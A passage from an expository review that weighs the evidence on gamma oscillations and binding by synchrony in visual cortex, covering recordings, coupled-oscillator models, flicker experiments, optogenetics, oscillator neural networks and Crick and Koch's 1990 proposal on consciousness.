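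Hermes and colleagues also reanalysed recordings from another patient who had viewed 72 pictures of faces, houses, limbs and cars. At one V1 electrode, 32 of the pictures produced no significant gamma oscillations, and at another, 33 produced none, though nearly all the pictures produced a broad rise in power. One photograph of a car set off a large oscillation and another did not. Because all the pictures contained recognisable things, they concluded that gamma oscillations are not necessary for seeing.

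Pascal Fries, the senior author of the monkey study, disputed this in *Gamma or no gamma, that is the question* (2014). He argued that sensitive measures can detect gamma for natural images, for noise and even without a stimulus. Hermes, Miller and colleagues replied in *Gamma oscillations in visual cortex* (2015) that the supposed oscillation for noise was at about 130 Hz, far above the usual gamma range, and did not recur across patients and conditions. They had also found gamma coherence between sites for gratings but not for noise. They accepted that nobody can rule out a rhythm too weak for the instruments to detect, but pointed out that gamma strength varied more than tenfold between stimuli in both the human and the monkey data.

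Part of the disagreement probably comes from differences in sensitivity. Brunet and colleagues averaged over about 40 electrodes and at least 15 viewings of a typical photograph. In the reanalysis, Hermes and colleagues tested single electrodes on six viewings of each picture, so they could easily have missed a weak rhythm that the averaging would detect. *Human visual cortical gamma reflects natural image structure* also cites a separate monkey study that found strong gamma during free viewing with fine electrodes inside the cortex. Natural images therefore probably produce some gamma in most cases, but the amount varies greatly.

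The results with noise patterns are weak evidence against the binding hypothesis, because the patterns contain no objects to bind. The results with cars and faces are better evidence, because viewers must group the parts of these images, yet the gamma rhythm was often too weak to detect. Defenders could reply that the hypothesis concerns the timing of spikes rather than the strength of the field potential, which is true, but neither study recorded the spikes needed to test that timing.

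Hermes, Petridou and colleagues later built a model that predicts the strength of gamma from the image itself (*An image-computable model for the stimulus selectivity of gamma oscillations*, 2019). Only a small subset of images produced large responses. The researchers proposed that gamma is a marker of gain control, in which neurons adjust their sensitivity to the overall activity around them. On this view, strong gamma indicates that an image has a certain visual structure, whether or not the brain has trouble grouping it.

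### Short bursts instead of a steady clock

Han and colleagues report that gamma in V1 comes and goes at random, changes frequency quickly, and keeps a consistent phase only briefly. The worked examples of binding by synchrony, by contrast, assume a rhythm that continues cycle after cycle.

Raju and Ray (2026), in *Differential burst dynamics of slow and fast gamma rhythms in macaque primary visual cortex*, measured gamma bursts in two awake bonnet macaques. Full-screen gratings produce two gamma rhythms in V1, a slow one at about 20 to 35 Hz and a fast one at about 40 to 65 Hz. An earlier study, *Large Visual Stimuli Induce Two Distinct Gamma Oscillations in Primate Visual Cortex*, found that fast gamma grows stronger up to full contrast, while slow gamma is strongest at middle contrasts.

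Averaging the strength of a rhythm over many trials hides the bursts, because bursts at different moments blend into what looks like continuous activity. Raju and Ray therefore used a method that rebuilds each recording from wave packets of different lengths and frequencies. It picks the packet that best fits the recording, then the one that best fits what remains, and so on. The length of each packet gives the length of a burst. They checked the method on artificial recordings containing bursts of known length.

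Slow gamma bursts started later and lasted longer than fast ones, even where the two rhythms were equally strong, but the typical number of cycles in a burst did not differ significantly. The most common length was around 100 milliseconds even for slow gamma, although some bursts lasted several times longer. A 100-millisecond burst contains five cycles at 50 Hz and two and a half at 25 Hz. The two kinds of burst overlapped in time, but no more than when the researchers paired slow bursts from one trial with fast bursts from another, so the two rhythms seem to occur independently.

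Short bursts are compatible with Singer's version of binding by synchrony, which needs only a few cycles to form a group. But they rule out a clock that keeps each object at a fixed place in the cycle throughout a fixation. Each burst would have to establish the grouping again, and the bursts at all the sites responding to one object would have to coincide. Where the two rhythms were about equally strong, each rhythm's bursts occupied roughly 60 per cent of the time the grating was visible. A neuron relying on that rhythm would have no label for the other 40 per cent, although the grating looked no less unified.

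Raju and Ray reproduced the difference between the rhythms in a simple circuit model. They doubled the time the inhibitory neurons took to change their firing, from 7.7 to 15.4 milliseconds, and stopped those neurons from inhibiting one another. These changes made the rhythm slower, and its bursts started later and lasted longer. They note that anything that alters such properties of a circuit will also change its rhythms as a side effect. A change in gamma during a task is therefore weak evidence that the brain uses gamma for that task.

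### How far the synchrony reaches

Gamma synchrony fades within a few millimetres of cortex, so it cannot directly link neurons that respond to distant parts of a large object. Roelfsema points out that neurons in human V1 that respond to a giraffe's head can be centimetres from those that respond to its legs, depending on the size of the image on the retina and where the person looks.

In Raju and Ray's recordings, the phase synchrony of slow gamma remained high across the few millimetres that their electrodes covered, while that of fast gamma fell quickly with distance. But slow gamma is partly below the usual gamma range, and its cycle of 30 to 50 milliseconds makes grouping slower. It also has not been shown to stay synchronous across the centimetres required to group the parts of the giraffe.

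Synchrony between areas is also weak, though binding a colour to a shape would probably require it. Roelfsema cites recordings by Jia and colleagues from V1 and the layer of V2 that receives V1's signals. Spikes in the two areas synchronised only weakly, and only when the neurons' receptive fields overlapped. The V2 spikes came about 3 milliseconds after those in V1, as expected from the time signals take to travel. If every later stage added a similar delay, neurons four stages on would fire 12 milliseconds after V1, about half a cycle at 40 Hz, which would put them in step with the neurons for a different object.

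### Communication through coherence

In 2005 Fries proposed that gamma regulates how one group of neurons passes signals to another. This theory, communication through coherence, has largely replaced binding by synchrony as the leading theory of what gamma does. It relies on the mechanism that Singer describes for reading the timing, in which spikes have a large effect only if they arrive while the receiving neurons are excitable. A sending group therefore communicates well only if its rhythm keeps a suitable, steady phase relation to the receiver's rhythm. A group in V4 that receives signals about both the red square and the green circle could lock its rhythm to the V1 neurons responding to the square, and later switch to the circle by changing the phase relation, without changing any connections. Communication through coherence uses timing to select which signals have an effect, rather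 than to mark which features belong together, so it could be true even if binding by synchrony is false.

Fries revised the theory in 2015 so that the sender's rhythm pulls the receiver's into step after a delay. A steady lag of 3 milliseconds between V1 and V2 is then no obstacle, because the receiver's excitable phase can also come 3 milliseconds later. Roelfsema objects that areas also communicate by several routes with different numbers of stages, so signals that left V1 together would arrive at different times and could not all meet the receiver's excitable phase. Han and colleagues, who are sceptical about gamma in general, still judged in 2021 that more studies supported the theory than opposed it.

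Schneider and colleagues (2021) raised a deeper objection, arguing that coherence between areas may be a result of communication rather than a condition for it. Roelfsema also raises this possibility. When V1 sends rhythmic spikes to V4, the spikes produce rhythmic currents at synapses there, so the field potential in V4 will be coherent with V1. This would happen even if the V4 neurons had no rhythm of their own and the timing of the spikes made no difference to how strongly they responded. If attention increased V1's rhythmic output, coherence would rise simply because V4 was receiving more rhythmic input.

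The objection is serious because, as Roelfsema notes, few spikes synchronise strongly enough to detect, so researchers often measure synchrony between areas using the field potential in one or both. Decisive evidence would be a demonstration in a behaving animal that shifting the phase of the sending area's spikes, without changing their number, alters the receiving area's response.

Besosa and colleagues reject the idea that gamma is a communication channel. They argue that its frequency and strength depend on local conditions, such as how strongly a circuit is driven and how quickly its inhibition acts, so the brain cannot set them freely to direct signals.

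### Weakly coupled oscillators

The main reply to Ray and Maunsell is that the image does control the rhythm, and that this is useful. The reply is based on the theory of weakly coupled oscillators, which describes when rhythms that influence each other will synchronize. Detuning is the difference between the frequencies two oscillators would have on their own, and coupling strength is how strongly each shifts the other's timing. In early visual cortex, a difference in contrast produces detuning, and coupling weakens with distance because connections between neurons become sparser.

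Karimian and colleagues use a standard equation for such oscillators, the Kuramoto model. For two of them with equal coupling in both directions, it becomes

θ₁′ = ω₁ + (K/2) sin(θ₂ − θ₁)

θ₂′ = ω₂ + (K/2) sin(θ₁ − θ₂)

Here θ is each oscillator's phase, θ′ is how fast that phase advances, ω is the speed at which it would advance alone, and K is the coupling strength. Let φ = θ₁ − θ₂ be the phase difference and Δω = ω₁ − ω₂ the detuning. Subtracting the second equation from the first gives

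φ′ = Δω − K sin φ

The detuning pushes the phases apart and the coupling pulls them back. The oscillators lock when these balance, so that φ′ = 0 and sin φ = Δω/K. A sine cannot exceed 1, so locking is possible only if

|Δω| ≤ K

For the two halves of the cushion, at 45 and 40 Hz, Δω is 2π × 5, or about 31.4 radians per second. If K is twice Δω, sin φ = 0.5 and φ = 30 degrees. Both groups then oscillate at 42.5 Hz, and the group for the fresh side leads by only 2 milliseconds, close enough to count as synchronous. If K equals Δω, they still lock, but the lead grows to a quarter of a cycle, or nearly 6 milliseconds. If K is 25.1, or 80 per cent of Δω, they cannot lock, but they take 333 milliseconds to drift through a full cycle, compared with 200 without coupling.

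Locking occupies a triangular region, called an Arnold tongue, on a graph of coupling strength against detuning. Karimian and colleagues model the coupling as K = γe^(−λd), where d is the distance across the cortex, γ is the maximum strength and λ sets how fast the coupling weakens with distance. Nearby groups can therefore lock despite a moderate difference in contrast, while distant ones need nearly equal contrasts.

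*A quantitative theory of gamma synchronization in macaque V1* tested these relations directly. The researchers placed two or three probes 1 to 6 millimetres apart in V1 of two macaques and showed gratings whose contrast differed between the probes' locations by up to about 43 percentage points. According to Karimian and colleagues, the synchrony matched the theory's predictions. The different frequencies that Ray and Maunsell found within one stimulus therefore do not by themselves prevent synchrony, because connected groups of neurons can adjust to each other.

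The theory explains why responses to similar, neighbouring elements would synchronise, which fits the Gestalt rules of similarity and proximity. But synchrony would still not reliably label whole objects. Responses to a large cushion with one badly faded side could split into two synchronised groups, and responses to two similar cushions lying side by side could merge into one.

### A texture experiment with human observers

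Karimian and colleagues asked whether human vision follows the same rules. Eight observers looked at a screen covered with small striped rings of random contrast. In one quadrant, the rings within a rectangle had a narrower range of contrasts than the rest, and the observers had to say whether the rectangle was upright or on its side. The average contrast was 50 per cent inside and outside the rectangle, so the observers could not use the average alone to find it. They kept their eyes on a central point, and the rings stayed on the screen for at most a second.

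The researchers used five levels of contrast heterogeneity (the spread of contrasts within the rectangle) as a stand-in for detuning, and five ring spacings as a stand-in for coupling. In every session, each observer completed 30 trials of each of the 25 combinations. If the brain groups the rings by synchrony, accuracy should be high when the contrasts are similar and the rings are close together.

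The researchers also gave the same textures to a model of V1 with 400 oscillators. The contrast of the rings set each oscillator's frequency, and the coupling values came from the macaque recordings, not the observers' answers. The researchers then tested how well the model's synchrony predicted human accuracy.

They report the results as odds ratios. The odds of a correct answer are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong, so an accuracy of 75 per cent means odds of 3. An odds ratio of 0.56 multiplies those odds by 0.56. The last column shows what an increase of one standard deviation in each predictor would do to an observer who starts at 75 per cent:

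| Predictor | Odds ratio | 95% interval | Accuracy, from 75% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrast heterogeneity | 0.56 | 0.41 to 0.74 | 63% |
| Spacing of the rings | 0.77 | 0.67 to 0.88 | 70% |
| Synchrony in the model | 2.19 | 1.38 to 3.33 | 87% |
| Difference in model firing rate, figure minus background | 0.58 | 0.46 to 0.73 | 64% |
| Average model firing rate in the figure | 1.07 | 0.98 to 1.18 | 76% |

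Accuracy exceeded 75 per cent only in a triangular region of the 25 conditions, much like the Arnold tongue in the model. Contrast heterogeneity and spacing also interacted, with an odds ratio of 1.27, so wider spacing reduced accuracy less when the contrasts were very mixed.

The effect of contrast heterogeneity provides little evidence about synchrony. At the highest of the five levels, the rings in the rectangle had the same range of contrasts as the background, so there was no figure to find. Accuracy should fall as the figure approaches that level under any theory. The effect of spacing can also be explained without synchrony. The widest spacing was 1.5 times the narrowest, which leaves fewer than half as many rings in a rectangle of the same size (1/1.5² = 0.44). An observer who simply judged how varied the contrasts were would have fewer rings to judge from.

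The model's success is more impressive because its coupling came from other animals and another kind of experiment. Synchrony also predicted accuracy better than either measure of firing rate, but its advantage over the difference in firing rate is uncertain, at only about 1.4 times the standard error of that comparison. The researchers used each oscillator's frequency as a substitute for firing rate, which they call an oversimplification. They also did not model attention or feedback, so the comparison does not test Roelfsema's account, in which both are essential.

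The researchers also tested whether the model could account for the effects of training. Over eight sessions the observers improved, and contrast heterogeneity mattered more, with its odds ratio falling from 0.52 to 0.30. The researchers added a learning rule that strengthened the coupling between oscillators that had synchronised, especially on trials the model would probably have answered correctly. They fitted the rule to the first two sessions of seven observers and used it to predict the later sessions of the eighth, with each observer left out in turn. The predictions matched the growth of the high-accuracy region reasonably well. When the figure moved to the opposite quadrant in a ninth session, accuracy fell back to about its second-session level, as expected if learning had changed local connections.

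One prediction was that stronger coupling would let the observers cope with wider spacing as training went on, but the effect of spacing hardly changed (an odds ratio of 0.99 per session). The researchers suggest that a limit on contrast heterogeneity hid the improvement, since training did not help once the contrasts varied too much.

The experiment's main limitation is that Karimian and colleagues modelled gamma rather than recording it. They showed that human accuracy depends on the image in much the way that synchrony in the modelled V1 does, but not that synchrony changed when the observers saw the figure. The model also contained only the figure, on the assumption that the background would not affect the figure's synchrony. Synchrony usually failed to mark the textured figures in Lamme and Spekreijse's monkeys, but those figures differed from the background in the tilt of their lines,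 whereas Karimian's differed in the spread of contrasts. Both results can therefore be right, but synchrony would then explain how people separate some textures and not others.

Even where it works, this mechanism is narrower than Singer's. The figure stands out because its neurons are more synchronous than those responding to the background. With two equally uniform rectangles, both groups of neurons would be highly synchronous, so telling the rectangles apart would still require each group to keep its own phase.

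## Experiments that impose, disrupt or simulate synchrony

Recordings of neurons synchronising when an animal sees an object don't establish that the synchrony helps the animal see it. To test that, experimenters have to change the timing of the spikes and check whether perception changes. Some have tried to alter the timing from outside the brain by making parts of a display flicker together. Others have altered it inside the brain with drugs or light, or have built artificial networks whose oscillations they can switch off.

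### Flickering displays

Sudden changes on a screen make visual neurons fire at precise times, so parts of a display that flicker together should synchronise the neurons that respond to them. If timing binds features, people should see those parts as belonging together.

Several experiments in the late 1990s found that people group visual elements more easily when the elements appear or change in synchrony. Marius Usher and Nick Donnelly (1998) showed the elements of one figure together and the remaining elements slightly later, after a delay too short for people to notice. This made the figure easier to group. David Alais, Randolph Blake and Sang-Hun Lee used four patches of moving stripes, which people can see either as one diamond moving upwards or as four separate patches. According to Rideaux, Badcock and colleagues (2016), in *Temporal synchrony is an effective cue for grouping and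 segmentation*, people tended to see the diamond when the contrast of all four patches rose and fell together. Mark Elliott and Hermann Müller (1998) used flicker at 40 Hz. People detected a square made of four corner pieces faster if four crosses in the same places had just flickered in step.

Other experiments found no effect. Manfred Fahle and Christof Koch (1995) used illusory triangles, in which people see sides between three notched discs where none are drawn. Moving the discs out of place weakened the illusion, but showing them at different times did not. Daniel Kiper, Karl Gegenfurtner and Movshon (1996) had people judge the arrangement of a region whose bars tilted differently from the bars around it. According to Rideaux and colleagues, people did no better when the region's bars flickered in step with each other and out of step with the background than when all the bars flickered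 at random.

The results may differ because the displays gave people different amounts of information besides the flicker. In Kiper's textures the tilt of the bars already marked the region, whereas the four moving patches were ambiguous without the flicker. Rideaux and colleagues conclude that timing helps most when spatial cues are ambiguous or missing. This suggests flicker is one weak cue among several. If synchrony were the signal the brain uses to bind features, flicker that contradicted the tilt should have disrupted grouping, because both cues would act on that signal.

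### Is it timing or contrast?

The most striking positive result came from Lee and Blake (1999), who filled a screen with small striped patches. In every frame, the stripes in each patch shifted one step forwards or backwards. All the patches in a central rectangle reversed direction at the same random moments, and all the patches around it reversed at other random moments. No single frame showed the rectangle, yet people could easily see its shape. Lee and Blake concluded that the visual system compares the timing of changes across distant patches with great precision.

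Farid and Adelson (2001), in *Synchrony Does Not Promote Grouping in Temporally Structured Displays*, proposed a simpler explanation. Early visual neurons combine light over roughly ten frames. By chance, the stripes in the rectangle will sometimes alternate between forwards and backwards for that long, so that they jitter in place, while the stripes outside keep moving one way. After the neurons combine the frames, the two regions differ in contrast. An observer could then see the rectangle by its contrast, without comparing the timing of any two patches.

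To separate the two explanations, Farid and Adelson replaced the stripes with dots drifting inside a grid of 15 by 15 small windows. In one version, the dots turned by 180 degrees and retraced their path, which produces the same contrast difference. In the others, they turned by 140, 120 or 90 degrees, so they zigzagged or wandered instead of returning to their earlier positions. This removed nearly all the contrast difference, but every dot in the rectangle still turned at the same moment.

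Three observers judged whether the rectangle was upright or on its side. They were almost always right when the dots retraced their path and close to chance when the dots turned by smaller angles. Accuracy was slightly above chance for the 140-degree zigzag, where a little of the contrast difference remained. This result weakens one possible defence of binding by synchrony, that a 90-degree turn is a weaker event than a full reversal and so synchronises neurons less. A 140-degree turn is most of a reversal, so it should have preserved much more than a trace of the effect. Although there were only three observers, the drop in accuracy was too large for chance to be a likely explanation.

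Rideaux and colleagues designed a display to which this explanation does not apply. It contained 172 striped patches. In some, called signal patches, the stripes drifted in a way that fitted a single overall motion, and 15 observers had to report its direction. The signal patches were scattered among patches with random drift, so a contrast difference could not outline a shape. All patches drifted randomly for the first 640 milliseconds of each trial. The signal patches then began to drift in line with the overall motion, and in one condition their stripes also jumped by half a cycle at that moment.

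With the jump, observers needed a smaller share of signal patches than when the drift changed without one (a difference with a 95 per cent interval of about 1 to 18 percentage points). They still needed 40 to 50 signal patches, so they were combining many patches rather than picking out one. In a later experiment in the series, the grouping lasted an estimated 200 milliseconds on average.

Timing can therefore help people group things when form and contrast do not. But a synchronous jump also makes the neurons responding to the signal patches briefly fire more than their neighbours, and attention could select the patches that had just changed. Binding by rate enhancement would predict the same benefit. The researchers had also expected that making all the patches jump at once would impair performance by binding signal to noise, but performance did not suffer.

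### How flicker differs from an internal rhythm

Elliott came to doubt that experiments like his own reveal much about neurons. Elliott, Shi and Kelly (2006), in *A Moment to Reflect upon Perceptual Synchrony*, point out that people often see events as simultaneous when they are not. Repeating events can seem simultaneous when they are up to about 55 milliseconds apart, more than two cycles at 40 Hz. Two parts of a display can therefore seem simultaneous even when the neurons responding to them fire in different gamma cycles.

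Perceived simultaneity is also a poor way to sort features into groups. Suppose three flashes come at 0, 40 and 80 milliseconds. The first seems simultaneous with the second, and the second with the third, but the first and third are too far apart to seem simultaneous. Object labels must be consistent, so if A belongs with B and B with C, then A must belong with C. Spike timing has a milder version of the same problem. With a tolerance of 5 milliseconds, spikes at 0 and 8 milliseconds would each match a spike at 4 but not each other, unless the brain keeps the groups well apart in time.

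Elliott and colleagues conclude that the flicker experiments reflect the length of this window and do not support binding by neural synchrony. However, they cite an experiment by Fahle that the window does not explain. In it, a figure emerged when its elements appeared only 7 milliseconds before or after the background. Some part of the visual system evidently uses much finer timing than people can report, although early filtering of the kind that Farid and Adelson describe might explain this.

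Flicker is an indirect test for other reasons too. Singer's hypothesis concerns timing that the cortex generates through its own connections, whereas a display imposes timing on every stage from the eye onwards. Flicker also changes how many spikes the neurons fire. Ordinary screens control timing only coarsely. At the 60 frames a second that Farid and Adelson used, the shortest possible delay is 16.7 milliseconds, two-thirds of a 40 Hz cycle. The evidence is also people's answers, not recordings from their neurons, as in the texture experiment by Karimian and colleagues.

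Supporters can dismiss the negative results by supposing that the cortex replaces the flicker's timing with its own, but then the positive results cannot support the hypothesis either, because the flicker would not have determined the synchrony that matters. Grouping things that change at the same time would also be useful to a visual system that bound features by some other signal.

### Bees without synchrony

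When an insect smells something, many of the neurons that carry odour signals out of the first relay in its brain fire in a shared rhythm. *Distinct Mechanisms for Synchronization and Temporal Patterning of Odor-Encoding Neural Assemblies* reports that a drug that blocks fast inhibition abolished this synchrony in locusts, while each neuron still responded to odours with its usual pattern of firing over time. The drug therefore came close to changing synchrony alone, which is what a test of synchrony needs.

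Mark Stopfer and his colleagues then used such a drug, picrotoxin, in honeybees, which they could train to recognise odours. They report in *Impaired odour discrimination on desynchronization of odour-encoding neural assemblies* (1997) that the drug abolished the synchrony in bees too. The treated bees confused odours with similar molecules but could still distinguish dissimilar ones.

The bees still managed the easier task, so the drug cannot simply have stopped them from smelling or learning. A general impairment might still show up first in the harder task, so the locust control is important, even though it comes from another species. Most likely, some later stage of the bee's brain uses the relative timing of spikes. This supports the claim that receiving neurons can respond to timing, which is one of the claims binding by synchrony depends on.

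The bees had to tell one odour from another, so the experiment tested identification, not whether synchrony binds features into objects. Similar odours activate many of the same neurons, and timing could add information about which odour is present. A test of binding would present two odours at once and require the bee to work out which components belong to which source. Stopfer and his colleagues suggest that timing could help the brain separate such overlapping patterns, but their experiment did not examine this.

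### Driving the cortex with light

Optogenetics lets experimenters add a rhythm as well as remove one. They give chosen neurons a gene for a light-sensitive channel, so that light makes them fire. Joshua Siegle, Dominique Pritchett and Christopher Moore (2014) did this with the fast-spiking inhibitory neurons in the part of the mouse cortex that receives signals from the whiskers. They flashed the light 40 times a second, and each flash made the inhibitory neurons fire together, which briefly silenced their neighbours, as in the circuit models of gamma.

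The mice had to lick when they felt their whiskers move. They became better at detecting faint movements when the rhythm was switched on. In one experiment they also became worse at detecting strong ones, but Brown University (2014), where Moore worked, reported that other experiments showed no such loss. Pritchett compared the pattern to attention, which can favour a faint stimulus over an obvious one.

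A further experiment tested timing more precisely by moving the whiskers in a regular rhythm and varying the delay between the light flash and the movement. Detection of faint movements improved at only one of the five delays, 12.5 milliseconds, and was unchanged or worse at the other four. A signal from the whiskers takes 8 to 10 milliseconds to reach the cortex, so at the 12.5-millisecond delay it arrived 20.5 to 22.5 milliseconds after the flash, when the inhibition had worn off and the next flash was still a few milliseconds away.

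The light and the touch were the same at every delay, so the difference must have come from their relative timing. This comes close to the demonstration needed for communication through coherence. The main reservation is that the experimenters created the rhythm. *Cell-Type and State-Dependent Synchronization among Rodent Somatosensory, Visual, Perirhinal Cortex, and Hippocampus* notes that there was surprisingly little evidence of a narrow gamma rhythm in this area under natural conditions. Earlier studies had reported more gamma power there but not checked whether it formed a peak or was part of a broad rise.

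Driven gamma can also change how strongly an animal reacts. In *Gamma oscillations in somatosensory cortex recruit prefrontal and descending serotonergic pathways*, researchers drove the same type of inhibitory neuron at 40 Hz in the hind-paw area of the mouse somatosensory cortex. Gamma power roughly doubled, and the mice became hypersensitive to stimulation of the paw. In both mouse experiments, the animals responded to one stimulus at a time, so they had nothing to group.

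In their 2014 paper *Cortical neural populations can guide behavior by integrating inputs linearly, independent of synchrony*, Mark Histed and John Maunsell reported a case in which timing did not matter. They made excitatory neurons in the visual cortex of mice sensitive to light and trained the animals to report when the light activated these neurons. Some trials used a short pulse that packed the extra spikes into a few milliseconds, while others used a weaker pulse that spread them over as much as 100 milliseconds. The total amount of light predicted how often the mice detected the stimulation. Neither short pulses nor trains of pulses at gamma frequencies gave any advantage.

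The two results with light are compatible. Siegle's group drove inhibitory neurons, which created a cycle of high and low excitability, and the touch signal had to arrive at the right point in that cycle. Histed and Maunsell added spikes to a cortex without an imposed cycle, so there was no right moment for them to arrive. Their result is still a difficulty for binding by synchrony, which assumes that spikes have more effect when they arrive together. However, the mice only had to detect that something had happened. A count of spikes is enough for that, but not for telling which of several active neurons respond to the same object.

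Steady light is also not always a fair comparison for rhythmic light, because it can produce a gamma rhythm itself. In anaesthetised cats, *Cortical gamma-band resonance preferentially transmits coherent input* reports that slowly brightening the light produced gamma once the excitation passed a threshold. Above it, the rhythm became stronger and faster, much as it does when the contrast of a picture increases.

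Researchers have also used light to activate excitatory neurons in V1 of macaques. *Integration of cortical population signals for visual perception* finds that signals from different patches combine in perception depending on how far apart the patches are and which orientations they prefer. It does not examine whether the relative timing of the signals matters.

The same technique could test binding directly in the curve-tracing task. An experimenter would add the same number of spikes to neurons on both curves, in step on some trials and half a cycle apart on others. If synchrony binds, the monkey should confuse the two curves more often when the added spikes are in step, whereas the timing should make no difference if firing rate binds. None of the experiments with light described here tested two competing groups of neurons in this way.

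Singer and Effenberger (2025), in *Oscillations in Natural Neuronal Networks*, go further and write that no experiment has yet provided causal evidence that oscillations have a function. This is fair for binding but too strong in general, given the bee and whisker experiments. They attribute this lack of evidence to the dense connections in the cortex, which mean that changing one variable changes everything else. Light that imposes a rhythm, for instance, also alters firing rates and the balance between excitation and inhibition. They therefore used a simulated network in which they could change the oscillation alone.

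### Networks of oscillators

Effenberger, Carvalho and colleagues (2025), in *The functional role of oscillatory dynamics in neocortical circuits*, describe this network, which they call a harmonic oscillator recurrent network. Singer is one of the researchers. Each node stands for a small circuit of excitatory and inhibitory neurons and behaves like a weight on a spring. It has a position x, which represents its activity, and a velocity y. At each time step the two change as follows:

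y(t+1) = y(t) + α tanh(I_rec/√n + I_ext) − 2γ y(t) − ω² x(t)

x(t+1) = x(t) + y(t+1)

The tanh term is the push that the node receives. I_rec is the input from the network's own connections, n is the number of nodes, and I_ext is the input from the stimulus. The tanh function keeps the push between −1 and 1 however large the input, and α sets how strongly the node responds to the push. The last term, ω² x(t), pulls the node back towards zero like a spring, and ω determines how fast it swings. The term 2γ y(t) acts as friction.

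After a single push, a node with little friction keeps swinging. If ω is 2π/28, one swing takes about 28 steps. After one swing, about 75 per cent of its size remains when the friction γ is 0.01, but only about 4 per cent when γ is 0.1. Once γ exceeds ω, the node returns to rest without swinging. By raising γ, the researchers could turn an oscillator into a node that only sums its input, with the sum fading over time, without altering any connection.

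Most of the tests used a standard collection of handwritten digits, each a picture of 28 by 28 pixels. The network received the pixels one at a time, row by row, and had to classify the digit after the last of the 784 steps. A vertical stroke crosses each row at the same place, so it produces a pulse every 28 steps. A node that oscillates once every 28 steps resonates with these pulses. In a harder version, the researchers shuffled the pixels in a fixed random order, which destroys this regularity. Other tests used spoken digits or had the network predict an irregular time series.

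For comparison, they trained networks of nodes that do not oscillate, including two widely used types with gates that control what the network remembers. They matched the networks by the number of values that training could adjust. With about 2,500 such values, the oscillator network had 43 nodes and the gated networks had 25 and 22. The oscillator networks learned faster, tolerated more noise and were more accurate, especially when the networks were small. Raising the friction until the nodes stopped oscillating made the oscillator networks less accurate.

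The friction test is the best evidence that oscillation itself helps these networks, but some of the benefit may come from how engineers train them. The researchers report that networks of simple non-oscillating nodes sometimes did well too, because in both designs each new state adds to the previous one, which keeps training stable. They also say that oscillations can affect the training signal helpfully. The training procedure, backpropagation, adjusts a network's connections by working backwards from its errors. Singer and Effenberger call it physiologically implausible, and a brain that learns differently might not gain the same benefit.

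The researchers addressed this by adjusting the internal connections with simple learning rules based on correlation. In networks whose nodes had different frequencies, strengthening the connections between nodes with correlated activity improved accuracy, as Singer's account of learning in the cortex would predict. In networks of identical nodes, the opposite rule worked best because the nodes began almost completely synchronised and had to desynchronise before they could represent different digits.

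A simulation can show that a mechanism is capable of a task, and that a model performs worse without it. Finding out whether the brain uses the mechanism requires experiments on brains. The oscillator networks resemble the cortex in several ways, including travelling waves and connections that weaken with distance. These resemblances make the model more plausible, but circuits that oscillate as a by-product of inhibition would also produce waves. The Ernst Strüngmann Institute's *Researchers discover novel computational principle based on oscillatory brain dynamics* (2025) therefore overstates the result in claiming compelling evidence about how the brain processes information.

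### From labels to waves

Singer's account of synchrony's role has changed along with the method. He used to treat synchrony mainly as a label, but he and Effenberger now compare the cortex to a pond into which someone throws stones. Each stone sends out waves, the waves cross, and the pattern on the surface depends on where and when all the stones landed. Sensors floating in the pond could usually recover this information while the waves last. They propose that an object likewise corresponds to a pattern of waves across the whole network, and that every node carries some information about it.

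Waves can carry information about more than one stimulus. When Effenberger and colleagues presented two stimuli in succession, a simple classifier could identify both from the same stretch of activity. In another test, they flashed each digit for a single step onto a grid of 14 by 14 nodes and read out the answer 150 steps later. The network identified about 90 per cent of the digits correctly. A simple linear classifier applied directly to the pixels does about as well, however, so this test shows that waves can store a picture, but not that they analyse it better.

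The role of synchrony is less straightforward in this account than in the original hypothesis. As the identical-node networks learned, overall phase synchrony fell, and more complicated correlation patterns appeared, which differed from digit to digit. Effenberger and colleagues still see a link to binding by synchrony, because nodes that respond to related features form a group whose activity becomes both synchronised and stronger. But if synchrony and strength rise together, the simulation cannot distinguish Singer's hypothesis from binding by rate enhancement.

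Singer draws a stronger conclusion in the Ernst Strüngmann Institute's announcement, where he describes the work as confirming that synchronised oscillations can bind features. The tests do not support this, because none of them required binding. Each picture contained one digit, and the network only had to name it. Showing two stimuli in succession did not require binding either, since a classifier can identify a 3 and a 7 without working out which strokes belong to which digit. A test comparable to the red square and the green circle would show the network two coloured digits at once and require it to name the colour of one.

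The newer account, based on crossing waves, is also harder to test with recordings because, unlike the original hypothesis, it makes no definite prediction about a given pair of neurons. Effenberger and colleagues accept that testing it will require recording from very many sites at once, within and between areas. The negative results from monkeys therefore count much less against the idea of computing with waves than against the idea of labelling objects, partly because the newer idea predicts less.

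Some machine-vision networks still use the older idea. In *Complex-Valued Autoencoders for Object Discovery* (2022), Sindy Löwe and colleagues gave each unit a strength, which indicates whether a feature is present, and a phase, which can indicate which object the feature belongs to. They trained the network only to reproduce simple pictures of a few shapes, and the phases came to differ between the shapes. Training thus supplies the grouping computation that Shadlen and Movshon found missing from the synchrony hypothesis. But a separate clustering program then sorts the pixels by phase, so the network does not show how neurons could read the phase labels. Effenberger and colleagues point to a related attempt by Liboni and colleagues, who use travelling waves to divide an image into objects.

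## Crick and Koch's proposal that 40 Hz oscillations underlie visual awareness

Most of the evidence so far concerns whether synchrony binds features. Crick and Koch (1990) made a further claim about awareness, the year after Singer's group reported synchrony between distant sites in cat cortex. In *Towards a neurobiological theory of consciousness*, they complained that most work in psychology and neuroscience ignored consciousness, and argued that only an explanation in terms of neurons would solve the problem in the long run. They called their theory a programme for research rather than a detailed model, and said that others had already proposed most of its parts.

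### What they left aside

Crick and Koch did not define consciousness, because a definition adopted before anyone understands the subject would probably mislead. They also left its function open, since it is hard to work out what something is for without knowing what it is. They postponed self-consciousness, the will, and whether octopuses or flies are conscious.

Crick and Koch also postponed the question of whether one person's red looks the same as another's. Some philosophers hold that such qualities of experience, known as qualia, are private and therefore beyond the reach of science. Crick and Koch thought researchers might one day make a plausible case that two people see red alike. To judge that, researchers would need to know exactly which activity in the human brain goes with seeing red.

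The remaining question was how the neural processes that accompany consciousness differ from those that do not. Crick and Koch assumed that pain, vision and other forms of consciousness share one or a few basic mechanisms, so explaining one form would largely explain the others. They chose vision because the visual system is fairly similar in humans and other primates, scientists had already studied it intensively, and vision seemed simpler than self-awareness. They also assumed that higher mammals have some of the essential features of consciousness, which made recordings from cats and monkeys relevant.

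Crick and Koch distinguished the mechanism of consciousness from other things that consciousness depends on. The reticular activating system, deep in the brain, has to arouse the cortex for consciousness to occur, but they compared treating it as the basis of consciousness to mistaking a television's power supply for the part that makes it a television.

### Three types of binding

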